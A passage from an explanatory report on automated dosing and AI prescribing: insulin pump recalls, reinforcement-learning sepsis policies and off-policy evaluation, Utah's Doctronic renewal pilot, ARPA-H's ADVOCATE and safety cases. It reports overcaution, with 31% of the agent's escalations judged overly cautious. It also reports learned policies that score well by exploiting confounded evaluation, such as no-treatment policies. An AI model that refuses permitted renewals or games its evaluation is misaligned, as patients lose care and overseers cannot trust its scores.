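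The diuretic agent has no pump, and its patient takes tablets by hand. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a randomised trial of a similar arrangement, in which software set the doses and people injected them. Neither group of 42 had a case of severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. One participant in the software group had prolonged high glucose because the insulin had spoiled, a problem that dosing software cannot correct for unless somebody reports it.

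### Two recalls

On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that displays information from its t:slim X2 pump and gives limited control over it. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone restarting it each time. The added Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the recall covered 85,863 devices, and by 15 April the company had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths.

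The fault began in a phone app, not in the dose calculation, and drained the pump's battery. This disabled the fallback too, because the preset basal rate needs the same battery as the automatic mode. Tandem began the recall in March and told users to install version 2.7.1, but in August Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged that some customers' batteries were still draining early. Version 2.8.2 followed on 20 August. In the meantime, users were supposed to keep the pump charged, especially before sleep, and carry other supplies for taking insulin.

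In the second recall, on 24 November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that gave glucose readings below the true level. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reported that about 3 million sensors were affected and that none of the deaths was in the United States.

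This fault is the reverse of the overdose example. Someone whose reading is falsely low may eat sugar or skip insulin, and glucose that is already high climbs further. An automated pump connected to such a sensor would likewise suspend insulin because it predicted a low, so the feature that protects against overdose would withhold insulin the person needed. The FDA doesn't say how many of the injured people used automated pumps, so these figures can't serve as an injury rate for closed-loop systems. It advised patients to use a blood glucose meter, a check that doesn't rely on the faulty sensor, whenever the sensor's reading doesn't match their symptoms.

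Closed-loop anaesthesia uses the same basic design. Software estimates the depth of anaesthesia from electrodes on the forehead and adjusts the drug's flow. Some ventilators similarly adjust a patient's breaths to measured oxygen and carbon dioxide. The body responds within seconds or minutes, and an anaesthetist or intensive care nurse is usually close by, so failures outside the algorithm are easier to catch than in a person asleep at home. All these controllers hold a measurement near a target someone else has chosen, without testing whether that target is good for the patient.

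### Learning a dosing policy from records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, but they disagree about treatment targets, and the best mix for a given patient is uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn the best mix from past records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Their system, the AI Clinician, used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the sequence of decisions with the highest total reward.

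The team trained on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions from a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, into 750 clusters. Each cluster is a "state", and the method treats all patients in a state as alike. An action is one of five fluid doses combined with one of five vasopressor doses, which gives 25 possible actions. The team counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The method assigned a reward of +100 if a patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

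From these counts, the computer can work out the value *Q* of every dose in every state:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = sum over next states *s′* of *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s′*) + γ × (highest *Q* available in *s′*)]

*T* is the estimated probability that a patient in state *s* who gets dose *a* moves to state *s′*, and *R* is the reward in *s′*. The discount γ, 0.99 here, makes later rewards count slightly less. The policy gives the dose with the highest *Q* in each state. It recommended less fluid on average, and more vasopressor, than the doctors gave. In a second database of 79,073 admissions, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

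The choice of reward was deliberate. Jeter and colleagues, who criticised the AI Clinician, suggested faster loops that respond to falling blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), citing trials in which different blood pressure targets made no difference to mortality and arguing that improving short-term numbers can worsen survival. They have a point, since a diuretic policy rewarded for weight loss would favour high doses regardless of the effect on the patient's kidneys. But a reward that arrives only at the end makes it much harder to tell which of a dozen or more decisions helped.

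### Off-policy evaluation

Nobody had treated a patient with the AI Clinician's doses, so its developers had to estimate how well patients would have done. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from records of patients whom clinicians treated under another. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the standard method, importance sampling:

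estimated value = (1 ÷ *N*) × sum over patients *n* of *w*ₙ × *R*ₙ

*w*ₙ = product over steps *t* of π_new(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ÷ π_doctors(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

*R*ₙ is patient *n*'s outcome, and the weight *w*ₙ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatments this patient received, divided by the probability that the doctors would. Suppose the new policy always chooses the same dose in a given situation, and a patient's three treatment decisions all match it. If doctors make those choices with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, the weight is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25) = 20, so this patient counts as 20 people. If even one decision differs, the weight is zero and the patient's outcome does not count towards the estimate.

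Over a long series of decisions, few patients receive the doses a learned policy would have chosen at every step. Gottesman and colleagues studied 19,275 sepsis patients with an average of 13 time steps each. If doctors chose the policy's dose half the time, and each choice were independent, about one patient in 8,192 would match at all 13 steps. The estimate of the policy's performance would then depend on whether two or three patients survived. Half is a generous assumption, since the actual fluid dose in the AI Clinician's second database was close to the suggested one only about 36% of the time.

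To reduce this problem, Komorowski and colleagues let their policy choose other doses 1% of the time, so that a mismatch shrinks a patient's weight without making it zero. They also used a weighted version of the formula, which makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias. They built 500 models, kept the one whose value had the highest lower confidence bound, and tested it on the second database. On a scale from −100 to +100, it scored 84.5 and the doctors scored 56.9.

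In a footnote, Gottesman and colleagues show how to convert such scores into death rates. The score is roughly γ raised to the number of steps, times (100 − 200 × the death rate). With γ at 0.99 and about 14 steps per patient, the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%. Hospital mortality in the second database was 16.4%, so the conversion works well there. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 1%. That estimate is probably wrong. It is very hard to believe that different doses of fluids and vasopressors would save more than nine in ten of the sepsis patients who now die, especially as Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed.

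Gottesman and colleagues found similar problems in their own experiments. Unweighted estimates varied by far more than the possible range of values. A steadier method, which also relied on a model of the outcomes, favoured the learned policy over the doctors. But the median scores for the learned policy, the doctors, random doses and no treatment were fairly close. The learned policy's possible advantage also disappeared under a method that did not use the model.

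### Confounding, states and rewards

The most serious objection is confounding, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Doctors give sicker patients more drugs, and sicker patients die more often, so the drugs can look harmful even when they help. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive care and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option that doctors had hardly ever tried.

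*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains why off-policy evaluation can give a very high score to a policy of never treating critical patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so most of those who died had been treated. Their cases get weights near zero because the policy would not have treated them, so most of the bad outcomes barely affect the score.

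Jeter and colleagues found that a zero-drug policy often outscored the doctors, and suspected that a bias towards untreated, healthier patients was also behind the AI Clinician's result. Komorowski and colleagues replied that their policy can't be benefiting from this bias because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do, which is a fair answer to the specific charge. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. But in explaining the zero-drug result, they conceded that the method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors, so a high score can't show that a policy is safe.

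They also said, as reassurance, that the AI Clinician avoids doses doctors almost never use. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. But with 25 actions to choose from, the average share is 4%, so 5% is a low threshold, and the recommended action did not exceed it in nearly a third of the states. The team agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" to set doses in a closed loop, and said it needed prospective testing.

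Decisions to stop treatment also cause confounding. When doctors turn to comfort care for a dying patient, the record shows lower doses followed by death. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, defined as those who received vasopressors, came off them by the end of the data and died within 24 hours. That rule would miss a patient whose doctors decided never to start vasopressors. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls this problem the "palliative confounder" and reports that a standard measure of prediction error fails to detect policies that have learned from it.

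The result also depends on how the developers sort patients into states. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, the figure fell to 14%. A patient's recommended dose could therefore change with the random starting point alone.

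The treatments available to an algorithm also affect what it recommends. When the only decision was whether to put a patient on a ventilator, the algorithm ventilated far more patients than doctors did, because it had learned to identify people who needed more care and had no other treatment to offer. The excess disappeared once it could also give fluids and vasopressors.

Even survival can be a poor choice of reward when the data come from ordinary records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tests learned policies for clot-preventing drugs in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients and traces the problem to the reward. A patient's outcome depends partly on how ill she was at the start, so a policy can earn a high reward by choosing whatever doctors usually give to milder cases. The policy then looks like an improvement even if the treatment makes no difference.

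### The 2025 vasopressin study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), known as OVISS, addressed the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low. These patients usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second, vasopressin, but the best time to start it is unknown. The study trained a model on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined hospital mortality with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, so the model got feedback before the end of the stay.

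In 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87%, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule would have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did (median 0.20 µg/kg/min against 0.37). After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' actions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

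OVISS is a better study than its predecessors because it examines a single yes-or-no decision, uses hourly data, and tests the rule in three outside databases. But among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors started it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. The study also counted hours as agreement when the rule did not recommend starting the drug and doctors did not start it.

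The result also depended on choices that have little to do with medicine. It was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used two-hour steps or weighted each part of the reward equally. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and death by a ratio of about 1.46 each. An unrecorded factor could plausibly be that strong, since the data lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control.

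Earlier randomised trials also cast doubt on the OVISS result. *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading AI studies, cites pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs that found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval that includes no effect. It concludes that the OVISS benefit is larger than expected and warrants caution, though it acknowledges that timing could matter. The intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician, in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

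A randomised trial, VASSPR, tests part of the idea. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, hospitals are assigned to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, though clinicians may depart from the assigned strategy for an individual patient. The trial can show whether starting earlier saves lives, but not whether the OVISS model picks the right patient and hour, because both strategies use fixed thresholds that people chose.

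### What carries over to language-model agents

Dose limits carry over most directly to language-model agents, because software outside the model can enforce them as a pump caps a correction dose. Limits reduce the size of a mistake, but a dose within them can still be wrong. Suppose the diuretic agent may prescribe between 20 and 80 mg. It reads the stale medication list, which shows 40 mg, and raises the dose to 60 mg. The order is within the limits, but the patient was actually taking 80 mg, so the agent has cut her dose by a quarter while her fluid builds up.

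A preset dose can also serve as a fallback for a clinical agent, provided that it doesn't depend on parts the agent uses. Tandem's pump couldn't deliver its preset basal rate once the battery was flat. A clinic that keeps its list of standing doses in the agent's software has the same weakness, because a server failure would take away both the agent and the list nurses need to replace it.

The evidence from insulin trials applies much less well to the diuretic agent, because an insulin pump's task is narrow. The pump works from a few numbers, mainly glucose, recent insulin and announced meals, and its developers can test the calculation across the whole range of plausible values. The diuretic agent works from a whole chart, and its developers can't test it on every plausible chart.

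Researchers are already applying learned policies to diuretics as well as sepsis. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) cites a simulation that used one hospital's past records to optimise loop diuretics, the class that includes furosemide, for people with acute breathlessness. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies language models to sepsis treatment. A language model may describe the patient better than 750 clusters can, but the objections about confounding and few matching cases remain because past records contain only the treatments that doctors chose.

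Feedback is also much slower for the diuretic agent. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes gives the pump 288 readings a day, and the pump can suspend insulin as soon as the level starts to fall too fast. The agent gets one weight a day and perhaps one potassium result a week. If it doubles the dose on Monday and the next blood test is on Friday, the patient may take four or five tablets before anyone can see that her potassium is falling.

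## Agents that renew or adjust prescriptions

An agent that only renews prescriptions doesn't have to calculate a dose, because it continues a drug that a clinician has already chosen. But it still controls treatment, and it has to detect when a patient should no longer be taking the drug. In January 2026 Utah launched the first US pilot of a renewal agent with the company Doctronic. A federal programme, ADVOCATE, is now funding agents that would also adjust doses for people with heart failure.

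### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah normally requires a licensed practitioner to authorise a renewal. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set such rules aside for a limited trial if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for Doctronic. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months as long as the company followed an attached safety protocol, Schedule B. Federal law doesn't allow AI prescribing, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

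Under Schedule B, a renewal takes five steps:

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside identity-checking company confirms who she is.
2. She uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
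4. The agent asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has side effects or allergies. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests she was due.
5. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the agent sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription to her pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI system. In the first phase of the pilot, a physician has to approve it before it goes out.

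The agent is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. It must escalate a case that falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information, or suggests that the drug may be harming the patient. Schedule B also requires escalation when a case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, but does not give their values. The patient can ask for a human physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

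These steps would catch the outdated medication list in the diuretic example. The patient photographs her old 40 mg bottle, Surescripts shows that a pharmacy dispensed 80 mg last week, and the agent escalates. But if her cardiologist had told her to take two of her old tablets, no pharmacy would have a record of the change. The question about other medicines could prompt her to mention the ibuprofen. Potassium monitoring is a bigger gap, because the agent asks whether she has had a blood test but does not need to see the result.

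### The drug list and the missing records

The agreement lists 192 drugs that the agent may renew, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, which are legally restricted because people may misuse them. The list includes furosemide, torsemide, spironolactone and chlorthalidone, all diuretics for which doctors normally order potassium tests. The Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, therefore incorrectly states that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

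This mistake weakens the memorandum's main recommendation. The office was deciding whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record. It acknowledged that pharmacy data lack laboratory results, blood pressure readings and notes showing that a doctor has stopped a drug, and that this information matters most in long-term illness. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline. One argument for this softer rule was that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most, but that is not true for patients with heart failure.

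The office's comparison with ordinary care is more convincing. Clinicians covering for colleagues often renew prescriptions from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, may give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. These refills are a stopgap, though, while Doctronic can renew for up to 90 days at a time. The office also cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict records requirement could exclude people with the most to gain.

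The office also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. A renewal agent could prevent only some of these deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. He counted the cost of the medicine among those difficulties, and faster renewal doesn't lower that cost.

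The office proposed tighter rules for a few drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the agent would have to ask about signs of bleeding and escalate if the patient reported any. For chlorthalidone, Doctronic would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. The office proposed nothing similar for furosemide or spironolactone, although they carry the same kind of risk.

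The memorandum also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. That leaves 190 drugs, the same number as in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists these two removals among the contract changes but not the new checks for blood thinners and chlorthalidone, so it is unclear whether those checks are in force.

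### When physicians stop approving each renewal

In phase one, which the signed agreement set at the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the agent sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. On Liu and Liu's scale, the agent moves from A2 to A3 at the start of phase two. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two, which conflicts with the agreement.

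The office has since changed the rule for leaving phase one. According to its FAQ, the pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each move. The new rule is stricter because 250 contraceptive renewals no longer count as evidence about blood thinners. But the threshold in the FAQ is a number of prescriptions, while the one in the signed agreement was a number of patients, and one patient can have several prescriptions. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

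The groups may also be too broad. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the office uses these as its groups, the nine would need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions in total. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, including statins and diuretics such as furosemide, and it could reach phase two with hundreds of statin renewals and hardly any diuretic renewals. Even 250 reviews of a single drug would reveal common errors much more reliably than rare ones.

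### The five-month results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, citing the state's data sheet, reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

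Some summaries give 97% agreement instead of 91%. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of recommended renewals at least one of the two was satisfied, according to Fierce Healthcare. Converted to 100 requests, the results look like this:

| Result | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal, first physician agreed | About 66 |
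| Agent recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | About 4 |
| Agent recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | About 2 |
| Agent escalated, physician agreed | About 19 |
| Agent escalated, physician thought it overly cautious | About 9 |

The 97% figure is biased upwards. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. For a fair figure, two physicians would have to judge every case independently. The second review still shows that part of the 9% reflects disagreement between doctors rather than a clear error by the agent.

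All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 200 requests, for example, the agent would have recommended 144 renewals, and the 95% interval around the 91% figure would run from about 85% to 95%. A smaller sample would widen the interval.

The choice between 91% and 97% could affect how much freedom an agent gets. Legion Health, which runs another Utah pilot, needs more than 98% agreement to leave its first phase, and Doctronic would fall short of that with either figure. Doctronic's pilot agreement lists the rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

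Physicians could also agree with a renewal that harmed the patient, because they judged each one on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent didn't learn that a patient's potassium had fallen too low, the physician might not know either, and both would approve a dangerous renewal. To measure outcomes, the state would have to follow patients after their renewals and compare their hospital admissions, blood tests and missed doses with those of similar patients in ordinary care.

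Doctronic's application to the state also relied on agreement with clinicians. It cited a study, co-authored by both founders, in which the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Most visits were for new complaints, so the study provides little evidence on whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for years.

About three months into the pilot, the office wrote on its web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who goes to hospital may not tell the company. Doctronic itself analysed the cases where the agent and a clinician disagreed, and rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that existing safeguards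 made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the board objected that the state had not consulted it beforehand and called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects and new interactions, and that without this check patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

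The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also noted that only 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said the board should have approved it in a public meeting.

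The physician's approval is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when nobody will review most renewals before the patient takes the drug. However, the board compared the agent with a careful reassessment at every refill, which patients often don't get in ordinary practice.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raised a further risk, "scope creep," in a commentary quoted by TechTarget. Once a system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the original version received. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overly cautious, in which case the 91% figure would then describe an older version.

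Because of the dispute, the office and the board now have a joint working group, and outside evaluators will examine new proposals. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) also reports agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools and report their findings to the state.

Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The office says in its FAQ that it must decide whether to extend the term, but doesn't say whether it has extended it. It also doesn't report that any medication group has reached phase two. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician approving every renewal. Doctronic advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", but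 the agreement allows this only from phase two. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review of the pilot, but gives no findings.

### Other Utah pilots

Legion Health's agent renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the agent may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. After the first 250 requests, physicians review the next 1,000 retrospectively, and their agreement with the agent must exceed 99% before they move to reviewing monthly samples.

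On 5 October 2026 Utah announced pilots with August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic-floor exercises. August AI's design resembles Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an identity check, a Surescripts search and renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for stable adults.

Nolla's acne app goes further because it can start a treatment. A patient scans her face, and the software grades the acne, checks her medical history and chooses among eight creams and gels. It must block or escalate the case if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A mistake would usually do less harm than a wrong diuretic dose because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay.

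| Pilot | What the agent may do | Cases a physician approves before release | Condition for less review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Office approval; no minimum agreement rate in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | First 250 requests | More than 98% agreement |
| August AI | Renew maintenance drugs for stable adults | All renewals in the initial phase | Written approval from regulators |
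| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and start a cream or gel | First 100 patients | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

A hard stop is a rule that makes the agent halt, such as the one for pregnancy. In its FAQ, the office requires two independent physicians to approve each of Nolla's early prescriptions, though HealthDay mentions only one. A severe adverse event would return the app to physician review of every prescription. The office also promises that a clinician reviews any AI diagnosis "before it changes anyone's care", but this won't be true once physicians switch to weekly reviews of prescriptions Nolla has already released. Nolla met the licensing board before its approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

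Utah appears to be the only state with pilots of this kind. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as states with programmes that can relax rules for AI companies. Wyoming was preparing one in January, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic has held talks with Arizona's regulators.

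### ADVOCATE and heart failure

ADVOCATE is a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research. The programme aims to build agents that can change a heart patient's medication, appointments, diet and exercise without a cardiologist approving each change. Such agents would be A3 or A4 on Liu and Liu's scale. ARPA-H announced the programme in January 2026 and chose six teams in September. The funding is $62 million, according to *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* (Hughes, 2026).

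Heart failure is a plausible place to try this. Treatment uses four classes of drugs, which clinicians introduce one at a time and increase over months while they check blood pressure, kidney function and other results. Atman Health (2026), one of the companies in the programme, cites registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three classes, and a count in which 1,454 of 3,143 US counties had no practising cardiologist. Some patients can't tolerate the full doses, so the 1% figure exaggerates how many people an agent could help, but many go without treatment that would benefit them.

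Atman, Tempus AI and UpDoc are building agents. Atman's agent will talk to patients and guide changes to their treatment. Tempus AI is extending its patient app to monitor health records and home heart-rate devices, and says its award is worth up to $9.5 million. The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin-dosing software in 2025. Stanford University will build a separate AI system to supervise the agents.

Atman separates conversation from clinical decisions. A language model reads the records and talks to the patient by phone or chat. It passes what it finds to a rules engine, which is software that always gives the same output for the same input. The engine has more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 profiles for adjusting drug doses. Before proposing a drug, it checks whether anything rules that drug out, and it records the reasoning and evidence behind each recommendation. UpDoc also uses clinician-written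 rules and checks every action its agent proposes against approved protocols, according to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*.

For the diuretic patient, the language model might pass on a weight gain of 2 kg, a furosemide dose of 40 mg and a normal potassium result from yesterday. The engine would apply its rules and perhaps propose 80 mg. A cardiologist could inspect the rule, and engineers could run it on thousands of invented patients before anyone used it. The engine could also block any dose increase if the agent has not supplied a recent potassium result. This design addresses a weakness seen in PhysicianBench, where agents failed most often on clinical reasoning.

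But the rules depend on the facts the language model gives them. If the model takes 40 mg from the stale medication list and misses the ibuprofen, the engine will make the same wrong recommendation every time. Its record of the decision will also look sound, because it applied each rule correctly to false information. The developers therefore have to test both the engine and how accurately the language model extracts the facts the rules need from a messy chart and a phone call.

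Kaiser Permanente plans to use the agents for heart failure patients across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, with shadow-mode deployments and randomised trials in ordinary care. Duke University will test them across five health systems and rural sites that use record software from two vendors. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* describes Duke's part as a national consortium.

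The randomised trials are essential because shadow mode, like the agreement figures from Utah, doesn't measure how the agent's decisions would affect patients. It can show that the agent would have doubled a patient's diuretic when her cardiologist didn't, but not how the higher dose would have affected her kidneys. A trial that assigns some patients to the agent and others to usual care can compare hospital admissions, kidney injuries and deaths.

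ADVOCATE has no patient results yet. The programme lasts 39 months, and the three companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months, or by about September 2028 if the period runs from the awards. Atman plans to begin formal discussions with the FDA in the first year. The 24-month deadline leaves little time to test a treatment that takes months to adjust. A trial in that time could show whether more patients reached their target doses and how often their potassium reached dangerous levels, but it would need many patients to detect a difference in deaths.

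## Building the safety case

Companies that want an agent to change heart drugs on its own will bring regulators test scores, shadow-mode logs and, eventually, trial results. They also have to present a safety case, which explains why those results justify letting the agent act without case-by-case approval. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) quotes an English health service standard that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case", and notes that British defence, nuclear and rail projects must also produce safety cases.

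A safety case has five kinds of content:

- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent does not raise a diuretic dose when the latest potassium result is low".
- Evidence is a test report, log, analysis or trial that bears on the claim.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- Context fixes the patients, setting and software version that the claim covers.
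- An assumption is something the writers accept without proving it, such as "the laboratory files each result under the right patient".

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. In Utah, for example, physicians' 91% agreement with Doctronic's agent is evidence, but it supports a claim of safety only if those physicians would have noticed a dangerous renewal. Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in rectangles, evidence in circles, and a diamond marking any claim not yet supported.

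### Standards and methods

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, sets out a repeated process for manufacturers. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and compares the results with limits it set beforehand. Where a risk is too high, it adds a control and then judges the risk that remains. It records this work in a risk management file and updates the file with reports from real use. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers can both follow it faithfully and accept different levels.

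In England, DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and clinics that put it into use. Both standards require the organisation to appoint a clinician as safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case report. This division of work suits an agent because the company can test whether its software blocks a dose increase when potassium is low, but only the clinic knows who answers the phone overnight.

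Jia, Lawton and colleagues complained in 2021 that such standards assume programmers write a system's behaviour explicitly, while machine learning extracts it from data. The University of York's method for learned components is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Teams go through its stages repeatedly, and evidence from one round can change the next design, as the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* explains. Applied to the part of the diuretic agent that works out a patient's current dose, the stages might produce the following:

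| AMLAS stage | What the team produces | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
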